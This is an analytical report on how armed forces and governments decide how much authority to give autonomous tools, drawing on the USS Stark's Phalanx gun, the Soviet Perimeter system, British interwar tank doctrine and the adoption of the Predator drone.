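# How organizations decide to trust autonomous tools in war and crisis

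## What it means to trust a machine with authority

Armed forces, governments and companies have long used machines that carry out part of a task with nobody steering them, from the torpedoes of the Second World War to today's AI systems. Each such machine raises the question of how much it may do before a person has to agree. That decision is separate from the decision to buy the machine, and it may be made years later or not at all.

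On the night of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet launched two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided, rapid-fire gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. The gun had an automatic setting, in which it would open fire by itself, but it was in stand-by that night. The ship never fired a weapon, and 37 sailors died, according to the formal investigation by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under freedom of information law. The Navy had paid for the gun and fitted it to the ship, and the crew had last fired it in March, but nobody had let it fire that night. Organizations also abandon tools much earlier, during development. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years developing an electromagnetic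 rail gun and cancelled the programme in 2021.

The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he kept the gun off automatic because on that setting it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The rules then in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. But caution does not fully explain the gun's setting. Its operator had left the room nearly twenty minutes before the missiles hit, the gun had intermittently failed one of its operability tests because of a badly connected wire, and the officer running the watch assumed that the jet would fly past. Brindel also said that the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile struck, but Sharp's investigators found that it stayed in stand-by throughout. Their account deserves more weight because they had heard witnesses and reconstructed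 events minute by minute, whereas Brindel was speaking about his own command three days after the attack.

### The terms

An autonomous tool is a machine or program that, once started, carries out at least one step of a task without a person directing it, even if people do the rest. *Evolving towards military innovation*, a study of how Australian Army officers see AI, defines autonomy as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input". That definition covers a gun in automatic mode, but it is unclear whether it covers a gun that tracks a missile by itself and then waits for a sailor to fire. This report counts both as autonomous tools, though the first has more authority. An AI agent is a newer kind of autonomous tool. It is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and acting on the results.

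Delegation means raising a tool's level of authority. An admiral can do this by written order, but it can also happen without any record, when a tired crew falls into the habit of approving whatever the machine suggests without looking.

Reliance is what people do with a tool's output, regardless of what they say about the tool. Brindel's combat systems officer had told him that the gun was operational, and Brindel told the press that the ship's defences had been in full working order. The crew still left the gun in stand-by while the jet approached. This lack of reliance does not prove distrust, because the officer in charge did not expect an attack.

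Existential pressure is a belief, among the people who decide for a whole state or organization, that it may not survive if it acts too slowly. The belief can be mistaken. The Stark was in mortal danger that night but the United States was not, so the ship's story shows how a navy handles a machine's authority when national survival is not at stake.

### Four levels of authority

A tool's level of authority is how much it is allowed to do on its own. The Phalanx gun had settings for the lowest and highest levels. The two middle levels below are hypothetical arrangements of the same gun.

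1. The tool advises. On manual, the gun's radar tracks an incoming object and warns the crew, who decide what to do. "It would not have fired, but it should have provided alarms," an official said of this setting in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*.
2. The tool acts after approval. Suppose the gun chose the target, aimed, and then waited for an officer to press a button.
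3. The tool acts unless stopped. Suppose it announced that it would fire in five seconds and gave the officer a button to cancel.
4. The tool acts alone. On automatic, the gun detects, aims and fires, and the crew learns of it from the noise.

When nobody is at the console, a gun that needs an officer's approval will not fire, but a gun that an officer can only veto still can. On the Stark, the gun's operator was away and the weapons control officer's seat was empty as the jet began its attack run. The difference also matters when an officer is present but slow or badly informed. The Stark's crew had very little time, since the first missile struck about two minutes after its launch and, by Brindel's account, they had only seconds once a lookout saw it. Choosing between the two levels means choosing whether to risk a missile getting through or a friendly aircraft being shot down when people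 fail.

It is hard to tell from outside how much authority a tool has. On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen. The missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, and the crew used a Phalanx gun, an official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The official would not discuss why a ship with several longer-range weapons had used the gun. The result would have been the same whether a quick sailor fired the gun or it fired automatically, so the success is no evidence that the Navy had delegated any authority to it.

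### Trustworthy to whom

Nearly everyone agrees that a machine should be trustworthy before it gets more authority, but different offices mean different things by "trustworthy." Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, describes how the US Defense Department would spend its money under each of three rival definitions.

Engineers consider a tool trustworthy if it passes its tests, resists tampering and corrupted data, and behaves in ways that independent checkers can verify. Organizations that take this view fund laboratories and verification, and wait for the results before fielding the tool. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, expects this approach to produce systems that are secure but brittle, or that never fully reach the field because nobody can supply the required assurance.

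Lawyers and compliance officials ask who will answer for a mistake. They want the tool to explain its output and a person to be involved somewhere in the decision. Plummer complains that these requirements mostly ensure there is someone to blame, while few units end up using the tool.

For the operators who have to use a tool, trusting it means expecting it to work when they need it. They ask whether it copes with a bad network, whether it reduces their mental load or adds to it, and whether it fails gracefully. Organizations that use this definition put money into interfaces and repeated field trials.

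Engineers, lawyers and sailors would have disagreed about how to use the Stark's gun, though each could have defended their choice as the safe one. An engineer would see a weapon that keeps failing a test and keep it out of use until somebody found the loose wire. A lawyer would see that the rules require the captain to protect his ship but count Iraqi aircraft as friendly, and would keep the gun on manual so that a named officer is responsible for every shot. A sailor with a missile two minutes away would want the gun on automatic immediately.

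Plummer wants the operators' definition to prevail, and proposes that Congress require a formal assessment of operators' trust before an AI system goes into production. Plummer cites a history of equipment that passed its tests and then failed or sat unused in the field, but doesn't compare tools that operators chose with tools that engineers or lawyers chose, which would be more direct evidence. Operators are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, so they can favor a bad tool. Brindel, an operator, kept the Phalanx off automatic for fear of hitting bystanders, so the three definitions describe priorities more accurately than they describe the people in each role.

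### Why armed forces take up new tools at all

An organization must adopt a tool before it can give that tool more authority. Scholars have debated since the 1980s why armed forces adopt anything new, and most start from the tendency of these organizations to resist change. Armed forces invest heavily in routines that suit their existing missions, and communities within each service have careers that depend on those routines.

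Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) traces military change to civilian leaders, who watch the balance of power and push their own services to change when a rival alarms them. In this theory, a foreign threat leads to change only if politicians see it and intervene. Because they lack military expertise, they work through "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who need political protection from their own institution. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* accordingly classes the theory as top-down. Posen's cases come from Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, and include Fighter Command, the force that defended Britain against air attack in 1940.

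Other scholars see rivalry as the main reason militaries adopt new weapons. Services compete for missions and budgets, and a service that fears losing a mission has a reason to back a new weapon before another service does. Owen Coté's 1996 dissertation on the US Navy's submarine-launched ballistic missiles is a standard work of this school. Branches within one service also compete, though some writers hold that rivalry between services meets fewer institutional barriers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists rivalry among the reasons the US military oversells new weapons, along with programme managers who skew their forecasts to win funding. Rivalry can therefore help bad tools get adopted as well as good ones.

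Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) describes innovation as an ideological struggle inside a military service over a new theory of how to win. Respected senior officers settle it by building coalitions and by using their control of promotions to open a path to command for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Small Wars Journal calls this account bottom-up, although it centres on generals and admirals. Innovation of this kind is slow because it depends on younger officers rising through the ranks, and a state that fears for its survival may not have that long.

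Dima Adamsky, in *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), compared how Russia, the United States and Israel responded to the "revolution in military affairs", the arrival of precision weapons and digital networks, and traced the differences to culture. The Australian study gives a small example of how shared experience shapes such responses. It drew on interviews with 17 serving officers and one civil servant about AI in command, and found that their attitudes to automation came from years of using the army's earlier digital systems. The researchers chose the interviewees, and interviews record what people think of tools rather than whether they rely on them. Still, the finding is plausible, and in practice it means that people judge a new machine partly by the last one they were given.

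The list has grown since. A survey in Small Wars Journal counts seven schools, and newer work tends to combine them. *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, does so, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The book gives leaders' beliefs the central role. All of these theories are mainly about adoption, so any of them might explain why the Navy bought the Phalanx, but they were not built to explain why a particular gun was in stand-by at 9:09.

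### Four dates, and the cases nobody remembers

Four dates help distinguish adopting a tool from delegating authority to it: its first demonstration, its first operational use, the start of its routine use, and the first time those in charge let it act without approving each action. A long delay between demonstration and first use may reflect doubt, or the tool may not have worked yet. The delay between routine use and permission to act without such approval is a better indicator of trust, because by then the organization knows the tool well.

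The fourth date is usually the hardest to establish. The Phalanx had an automatic setting by 1987, but that does not show that captains had permission to use it, or that those with permission did. The dates can also fall out of order, since a commander may authorize a machine to act alone before it has been used in combat.

Organizations give up on some tools before coming to rely on them. In 1966 the US Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The government opened the only operational site of its successor, Safeguard, in 1975 and closed it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. A Secretary of the Air Force once suggested that the airborne laser, a weapon carried in a converted 747 to destroy missiles, might rank with the atomic bomb and the jet engine, but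 the Pentagon mothballed it in 2011.

Histories of innovation seldom dwell on such tools, which distorts the lessons of the famous cases. Scholars have tended to count a reform as an innovation only if it made forces more effective. Rosen searched for clear cases of harmful innovation in the US military and reported finding none. *All the Ships that Never Sank*, a conference paper, argues that severe selection bias undermines the whole literature. Every sceptic looks like an obstacle in these histories because they leave out the ideas that sceptics were right to stop. The officers who had to choose could not tell whether the sceptics in their own case were right.

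In *Dangerous Changes*, Kuo (2022) looks for overlooked failures of military innovation and argues that innovation can leave a force weaker than before. Between the wars, Britain's army built armoured brigades almost entirely out of tanks, expecting them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery, and did badly with them in the North African desert. Kuo argues that the danger is greatest when a state's commitments exceed its resources, because the state then gives up proven capabilities before it has good evidence for the new ones. States under existential pressure are often in that position.

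The record of how crews use automated weapons overrepresents disasters, because disasters get investigated. Historians know what setting the USS Stark's Phalanx gun was on because two missiles hit the ship and an admiral took testimony. Nobody held hearings about the nights when a crew kept its Phalanx on manual and a harmless aircraft passed safely.

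## How a threat to survival changes the decision

The choice between a gun on manual and a gun on automatic comes down to comparing expected losses. It makes sense to delegate a step to a machine when

H > M + qC

H is the expected loss if people keep doing the step. M is the expected loss from the machine's ordinary errors if it takes over. In the last term, q is the chance that the machine makes a catastrophic error, and C is the loss that error would cause.

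Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles at a city, and every missile that gets through does 5 units of damage. Human crews stop 60 of them, so 40 get through and H is 200. An automatic battery stops 90, so M is 50. But there is also a probability q that the battery fires on a neutral neighbour's aircraft and brings that country into the war, which would add 1,000 units of damage. Delegation reduces the expected damage if 50 + 1,000q is less than 200, so q has to be below 0.15.

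If the raid doubles to 200 missiles and the success rates stay the same, H rises to 400 and M to 100, so the battery is worth using as long as q is below 0.30. Its owners can reasonably accept twice the risk of disaster, even though the machine hasn't improved. The real limit may be higher still, because a large raid can overwhelm human crews. If they still stop only 60 of the 200 missiles, H is 700 and the limit is 0.60.

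A threat to survival affects the decision mostly through H. An enemy can also raise H by making the human step harder, as when jamming in Ukraine cut the link between pilots and their drones. For a company, the expected loss may be a market taken by a faster rival.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows q for an unproven tool, but testing can set an upper limit on it. If the battery gets through 19 realistic trials without a catastrophic error, its owners can be 95% confident that q is below 0.15. They need only nine such trials to be equally confident that q is below 0.30. So the bigger raid justifies accepting a riskier machine and also less evidence about how risky it is, which is part of the case for emergency approvals. But the calculation holds only if the trials resemble the war, and no trial includes an enemy who has studied the machine and is trying to make it fail.

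The example also assumes that the missiles are already on their way. A battery left on automatic through a month without a raid can still make a catastrophic error, but it has no missiles to stop. If the chance of a raid that month is 1 in 100, the expected benefit of delegating drops from 150 to 1.5, and q for the month has to be below 0.0015. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 2,000 months without a catastrophic error, or more than 160 years of operation by one battery. This is a good reason to build a weapon with an automatic setting but keep that setting off until an attack looks likely.

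H can also change after the decision. Crews who no longer practise a task get worse at it, so going back to human control leads to greater losses than it would have at the start. The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and the neutral neighbour's passengers, who may bear some of them, have no say in where the battery's owners set the limit.

### Freezing and gambling

The formula describes what a calm planner would do with good numbers. Research on how people behave under threat leads to two predictions that seem contradictory.

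Threat rigidity is one way a threat to survival changes the decision. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that a threat to vital interests narrows attention and reduces the number of channels that bring in information. Control also shifts to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both effects push a person, group or organization toward the response it has learned best. An organization in this state would not use an untried autonomous tool.

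The three based their case on earlier research, including experiments on individuals under stress, and collected no new data. Applying those experiments to a defence ministry is therefore partly an analogy. Much of the later work concerns firms. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, and *Managerial autism* (Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) applied it to Australian firms that were growing quickly around the time of the global financial crisis. Neither study examined an organization that an enemy was trying to destroy.

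Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could be useful, although later writers mostly treat it as a failing. A drilled response works well against the kind of threat it was designed for, but according to the review *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, it tends to do harm when the threat is large, new and unforeseen. Training can weaken rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, which teaches aircrew to share information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. The theory's limits remain vague, and more than forty years after the original paper, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, were still asking researchers to clarify which threats make organizations rigid.

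The rival prediction comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, using hypothetical money. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000. People who see only losses ahead will accept a bad bet for a chance to avoid them. By this reasoning, leaders who believe their present course means defeat should be unusually willing to try an unproven weapon.

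That result depends on the loss being likely. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 5, 83% chose the certain loss, much as people buy insurance. Leaders deciding whether to use an autonomous tool often face both a probable defeat without it and a small chance of catastrophe with it. Prospect theory alone doesn't predict which will influence them more. The bets were also hypothetical, so the findings may not apply to a war cabinet.

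George and colleagues (2006) combined the two theories to explain how decision-makers respond to pressures on an organization's legitimacy. For military tools, which theory fits probably depends on whether the familiar response still seems to offer a way out. If it does, a threatened organization will probably do more of it, but if it looks like certain defeat, gambling becomes attractive. Time also matters, because a crew with two minutes can do little except what it has practised, while an army with ten years can reorganize itself around a new idea. The army can also gamble and still become rigid, by betting on the new idea and then refusing to hear bad news about it.

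### The British army's bet on the tank

In a study of harmful innovation, Kuo distinguishes two kinds of gap between what a state asks of a military service and the resources it provides. If commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, the service feels pressure to improve but can still experiment patiently. If both happen together, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch", officers start to fear that the service can't do its job. They become receptive to radical proposals, interpret weak evidence favorably, rush development and cut proven capabilities to fund it.

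Britain's interwar army, whose tank brigades are Kuo's main case, had both problems. The empire had grown from a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, while the army had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within about two years of the 1918 armistice. The government also told the services to budget on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years. Two military writers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, promised that fast tank formations would win major wars, police the colonies and cost less than the infantry and artillery they replaced. Fuller estimated that one of the new divisions would be worth at least four of the old ones in a great war.

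The army tested the idea, and the results were poor. In the 1927 exercises its Experimental Mechanized Force had to take high ground, but an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The next year's exercise ended in stalemate. In 1934 an unmechanized infantry division used mines and anti-tank guns to help beat a larger mobile force, and tank officers blamed the force's commander rather than the concept. Liddell Hart complained that umpires gave too much credit to anti-tank guns, which the exercises represented with flags because they were cheaper than real guns. The final pre-war design gave the armoured division a single infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

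In North Africa from early 1941, British forces usually had more tanks and guns than their German and Italian opponents but still lost. German units lured British tanks onto hidden anti-tank guns, which British artillery could have suppressed if the tank and artillery units had trained to work together. Two attempts to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk failed. A third succeeded, but the British lost many tanks, and the Germans took the port in June 1942. The British then went back to the methods of 1918, in which infantry advanced behind massed artillery fire with support from tanks. They held the line at El Alamein in July and won there in November. General Bernard Montgomery had told the medical services to expect 13,000 casualties in the November victory, and the army suffered 13,110.

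Kuo argues against several rival explanations. The army couldn't afford proper trials, but poverty alone doesn't explain its bad doctrine. The Versailles Treaty had banned German tanks altogether, so the German army had even less experience with them, yet it built better-balanced divisions. Technology doesn't explain the difference either, because both armies had it. Other historians blame a conservative officer corps that disliked machines. Kuo replies that every head of the army in this period accepted mechanization, and that most cavalry officers wanted it to succeed once the decision had been made.

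These replies are fairly strong, but the case leaves room for doubt. Doctrine wasn't the only thing that changed in 1942. Montgomery took command before the last two battles, and the Axis advance had already lost momentum. The improvement began in July, though, under Montgomery's predecessor, which supports Kuo's argument. The German comparison is weaker support than it seems, because in Kuo's theory a milder gap permits healthy innovation but doesn't necessarily produce it. One army's experience also can't show how often overstretched forces gamble successfully.

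The tank had a crew, so the British army was not delegating to a machine, but the error in weighing the two methods would be the same with an autonomous tool. The army underestimated the losses it would suffer with the new method, and it made the old method worse by neglecting infantry and artillery. Danger alone was not enough to cause the gamble. Germany's army was outnumbered and under treaty limits through the 1920s, but it expected to rearm, and it rejected two radical schemes for fighting without rearming.

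### Perimeter

In the British case, a failed gamble lost battles, but the Soviet Union had to decide how far to automate a weapon whose failure could destroy the country it was meant to protect.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces who was responsible for their control systems, firmly believed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s that the United States was willing and able to strike first. He described this fear in 1992 to Hines, Mishulovich and Shull for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders waited for radar to confirm it, which left about 14 minutes. The leadership could spend ten of those deciding and still launch its own missiles. If it waited longer, it might not be able to retaliate. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues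 that people who really knew the equipment doubted it could survive an attack, and so preferred to strike first.

Perimeter was a Soviet system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio bunker outside Moscow part of the codes that normally kept lower ranks from launching missiles, along with permission to operate independently. Instruments then monitored for nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of communications with the General Staff. If they detected both, the bunker would transmit a launch order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These would fly over the Soviet missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order to missiles that could fire without their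 local crews.

The Soviets tested the chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated the radio station, which sent the order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. That rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw what looked like an ordinary test. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start of active duty to 1985, and nobody has ever used the system in earnest.

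Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker decided. In Blair's version, a small team carried out mechanical procedures and everything else was automatic. In an account on Daily Kos (2009), three or four duty officers had a real choice. They used a checklist to confirm that the leadership had switched the system on, that contact with the commanders had ceased, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, they had the power to launch. In this account, the machine acted only after approval, but the approval came from these few officers instead of the country's leaders.

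Soviet engineers also designed a version without the officers. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had worked out how seismic, light and radiation sensors could launch the command rockets by themselves. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev turned it down, probably after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said that Akhromeev acted on Korobushin's advice and that the automatic trigger "was never realized".

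Korobushin told the same interviewers the opposite, saying that a fully automatic system was in place and nobody needed to push a button. When they asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he answered that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several interviewees agreed with him. But General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work on them.

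Surikov's account seems more likely. Engineers seldom falsely claim that their own design was not adopted, and Danilevich supports him. People also used "Dead Hand" loosely for both versions, so some witnesses may have been describing the one with officers. Still, the question remains open, because the records of Surikov's and Korobushin's interviews are summaries from notes and Korobushin was in a position to know.

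### Does a greater threat always bring fuller delegation?

In the missile raid, a larger attack made delegation more attractive because the loss from a catastrophic error stayed at 1,000. Perimeter is different because if it launched by mistake, the United States would retaliate and destroy the Soviet Union, which is the loss the system existed to prevent.

Let N be the harm from national destruction. Let h be the chance of destruction if people keep the launch decision, and m the chance if the machine makes it, leaving out mistaken launches. Then H is hN, M is mN and C is N, so the rule becomes hN > mN + qN. N cancels, leaving h > m + q. If full automation cut the chance of destruction from 3% to 1%, it would be worth having only if the chance of a mistaken launch was under 2%, however many people the country stood to lose. Higher stakes don't strengthen the case for delegation when an error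 would do as much harm as the threatened attack. A more likely attack can strengthen it, which fits the use of a system that stayed off until a crisis.

The benefit of removing the last few officers was also doubtful. Retaliation saves nobody once the enemy's missiles have landed, so an automatic reply protects a country only by changing what people do beforehand. The Soviet system could do little to deter Washington while it was secret. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes an article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in which two Soviet veterans say the system had another purpose, to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who was sure of a reply could wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching within minutes. The veterans may be remembering the system too favorably, but their account fits its secrecy. Even so, a bunker staffed by officers would reassure a nervous leader nearly as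 well as an unstaffed one, with less risk that faulty sensors would cause a launch.

Perimeter counts against the strong form of the claim. Fear of a first strike led Soviet commanders to automate much of the launch process, but if Surikov is right, they stopped before the final step even though the threat could hardly have been greater. If Korobushin is right, they automated that step too, but only for use in a crisis.

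The United States had the same problem but relied more on people. According to Blair, American commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The threat gave both governments a reason to delegate retaliation in case their leaders were killed, but it did not determine whether they should delegate it to people or machines.

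Keeping officers in the bunker reduces the risk only if they might refuse a launch that the checklist allows. They would be alone underground, with instruments showing that their country had been destroyed, and soldiers train to follow checklists. Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, what he would do in their place. Yarynich said he didn't know whether he would push the button.

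## How leaders' beliefs steer which tools are adopted

When a threat convinces a government that it must act, its leaders' existing beliefs about war partly determine what it buys. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who served as an Air Force intelligence officer, and Julia Macdonald, who studies decisions to use force, argue this in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). The book is a history of American investment in unmanned weapons from the First World War to the present.

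During the war on terror, Schneider and Macdonald interviewed the troops who call in air strikes. In their book's companion podcast, they recall Marines at one base explaining why they distrusted drones flown from thousands of miles away, especially when friendly troops were close to the target. One Marine then remarked that they might not like it, but unmanned was inevitable. The remark led Schneider and Macdonald to ask where that sense of inevitability came from, since somebody had decided to buy each of those aircraft.

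They use "unmanned" broadly, for any technology that puts distance between a person and an act of violence. This includes a sea mine, which explodes with no operator nearby, and a drone piloted from the ground, which may have hardly any authority of its own.

### Two beliefs and four services

Two simpler explanations, available technology and national wealth, account for part of the history. Late in the Second World War, American crews took off in bombers packed with explosives, then parachuted out, and another aircraft steered the bombers by radio. In 14 missions, four crew members died and no drone hit its target. More faith in the idea would not have made the technology work. The other explanation is that countries with more money and industry get more unmanned weapons. But neither explains why the United States bought remotely piloted aircraft instead of more long-range conventional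 missiles, why it did so little to improve its mines, or why the Air Force, a service of pilots, took the lead in aircraft with no pilot on board.

Schneider and Macdonald point to two beliefs. The first is that new technology brings revolutions in warfare. Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small think tank inside the Pentagon, helped spread this belief there. In the 1980s the office translated Soviet research on automation. Marshall also cultivated junior officers and civilians who later reached senior posts, as Carl Rhodes recounts in a review of the book for the Australian Army. The second belief is that the American public will not tolerate casualties. It took hold after Vietnam, and Schneider absorbed it during her military education.

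Believers in a military revolution wanted to find and hit targets faster, which made sensors and missiles attractive. Those who worried about casualties wanted to get people out of danger, so they were drawn to drones. In a review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Wes Hutto describes the two camps as rivals for investment. The revolution camp had more influence around the Gulf War of 1991, but the wars after 11 September 2001 shifted money towards drones.

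Each service then filtered these ideas through its own view of its purpose. Between the world wars, the US Navy gave mines and torpedoes the lowest priority, behind aircraft, submarines and carriers. The Air Force was more willing than the other services to adopt unmanned systems, but Schneider said at the book's launch at the Hoover Institution that it does so in ways that reinforce its core idea of strategic air power. Hutto adds, drawing on the book, that insecurity about its standing as an independent service led the Air Force to "gobble up" drone missions before anyone else could.

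The result was an arsenal dominated by expensive remotely piloted aircraft, which were well suited to tracking individual militants where air defences were weak. Schneider and Macdonald think that building this arsenal led the United States to neglect what it would need against an equally powerful enemy, such as cruise missiles, mines, resilient communications and early warning.

The study uses process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step and looking for evidence of each step. The aim is to establish who held a belief, whom that person persuaded, and which budget line changed as a result. The evidence comes from doctrine and other documents and from interviews with participants, including former defence secretary William Perry and former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall. This method can show that a belief came before the spending, which a simple correlation could not.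 It is weaker at establishing motive, because former officials tend to remember their own ideas as influential, and an officer who wanted a drone in order to protect a budget would still have told Congress that it saved lives.

### How spending makes a belief look correct

Suppose a defence secretary believes that the public will turn against any war in which many Americans die. The secretary then sees a dead or captured pilot, rather than, say, a missed target, as the main danger in an air campaign, and so chooses uncrewed aircraft. The department pays for the aircraft, and then for squadrons, schools and satellite links to support them. Ten years later it has thousands of people who know how to fight with drones and few who have worked on the alternatives. When the next war begins, the department has drones ready, and they look to everyone like the future.

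Hutto calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a phrase he takes from Donald MacKenzie's work on missile guidance. It can happen even if the original belief is wrong. Schneider now doubts the belief she was taught. Americans do turn against casualties when they don't believe in a war or think they are losing it, she said at the launch, but "it's not actually a clear story that Americans are casualty averse." Buying drones does little to test the belief, because a war fought mostly by remote control produces few American deaths and nobody learns how the public would have reacted to more.

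Remote control takes the pilot out of danger while leaving every decision with a person, so a leader who cares mainly about casualties has no particular reason to delegate decisions to a machine. A leader who thinks the faster side will win does have a reason, because waiting for a person's approval takes time.

### Events or believers?

Both reviewers admire the research but doubt that believers mattered as much as the title suggests. Hutto finds the causal path "somewhat ambiguous". Schneider and Macdonald mainly credit policy entrepreneurs, people who push a favoured technology when a crisis gives them an opening. But in their account, entrepreneurs fail when their technology doesn't suit the moment, and those moments came from Vietnam, the Gulf and 11 September. Perhaps the wars determined which weapons were adopted, and the successful entrepreneurs were those who happened to be promoting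 a suitable one. Hutto also says the book leaves unanswered whether the neglect of missiles and mines was the fault of the people involved or just bad luck.

Rhodes thinks the book underrates operational demand. Commanders sometimes want a tool because it does something nothing else can, whatever anyone believes about revolutions. Ukraine's forces adapted what was available and have often struck with commercial drones or close copies of them. Rhodes suspects that culture and procurement rules matter more in peacetime, and that battlefield adaptation is often more decisive once a war starts.

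Schneider and Macdonald accept that shocks create opportunities for change, and claim only that beliefs and identities influence which tools are then adopted. The best evidence for this is that the four US services came out of the same wars with different attitudes to unmanned weapons. Events alone don't easily explain that difference. The services' different missions explain it more easily, but a service's mission is hard to separate from its identity. Britain complicates the claim, because it also flew American-made Reaper drones over Afghanistan from 2007 without an equivalent of the Vietnam War or Andrew Marshall. It may have absorbed American beliefs, or it may simply have needed the same capability.

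### The Predator

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that could stay in the air for about a day while a pilot and a camera operator controlled it from the ground. Rhodes notes that it was not the most advanced system of its time, but crewed aircraft could not sustain such long flights for months.

The Predator drone first flew in July 1994 and was flying surveillance over Bosnia a year later. Weeks before it arrived, Bosnian Serb forces had shot down an American F-16, and its pilot, Scott O'Grady, hid for six days before Marines rescued him. The Air Force had shown little early interest in unmanned aircraft. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA in 1992, later recalled that the service would not help pay to develop a plane without a pilot. Yet in 1996 the Air Force took charge of the Predator, which the Army also wanted, and put trained pilots at the controls. Regular flights over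 the Balkans began that year, about two years after the drone's first flight.

Arming the Predator drone caused a longer argument. In the autumn of 2000 the CIA flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and one of them filmed a tall man in white robes who was probably bin Laden. Cruise missiles would have needed hours to reach the spot. Government lawyers concluded that an armed drone would not count as a cruise missile under a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union. In a test in February 2001, a Predator hit its target with a Hellfire anti-tank missile.

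The armed Predator drone worked, but US officials had not agreed on who would use it. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, deputies to the cabinet's national security officials decided in August 2001 that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with a Predator. They left their superiors to decide who would pay, who would authorize a strike and who would pull the trigger. On 4 September, CIA director George Tenet was still questioning whether someone in his job should operate an armed drone.

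A week later, the September 11 attacks ended most of that hesitation. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by 7 October. On the first night, a crew followed vehicles thought to be carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, while the CIA and the military command disagreed about whether to strike, and Omar escaped. The aircraft had changed little since officials argued about it in August, but they were now far more willing to take responsibility for its use.

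Events alone had not fully persuaded the Air Force. By 2008 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted much more aerial video than they were getting. Gates, by then defence secretary, told officers at Maxwell Air Force Base that April that getting surveillance aircraft into the war had been "like pulling teeth", and he blamed people stuck in old ways of doing business. He set up a task force to speed up deliveries. In June he dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, officially over the mishandling of nuclear weapons. The service went from about a dozen round-the-clock drone patrols in 2007 to roughly 60 by 2012.

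Seven years after the shock, Gates, a civilian, still had to push a service run by pilots to adopt drones, much as Posen's theory of military change would predict. This supports what Schneider and Macdonald say about service identity. It gives less support to their two beliefs, because Gates was acting for commanders who wanted better surveillance, which is Rhodes's point about demand. In the Predator's case, service identity looks like a convincing explanation for the slow adoption, but the pressure to adopt came largely from the wars.

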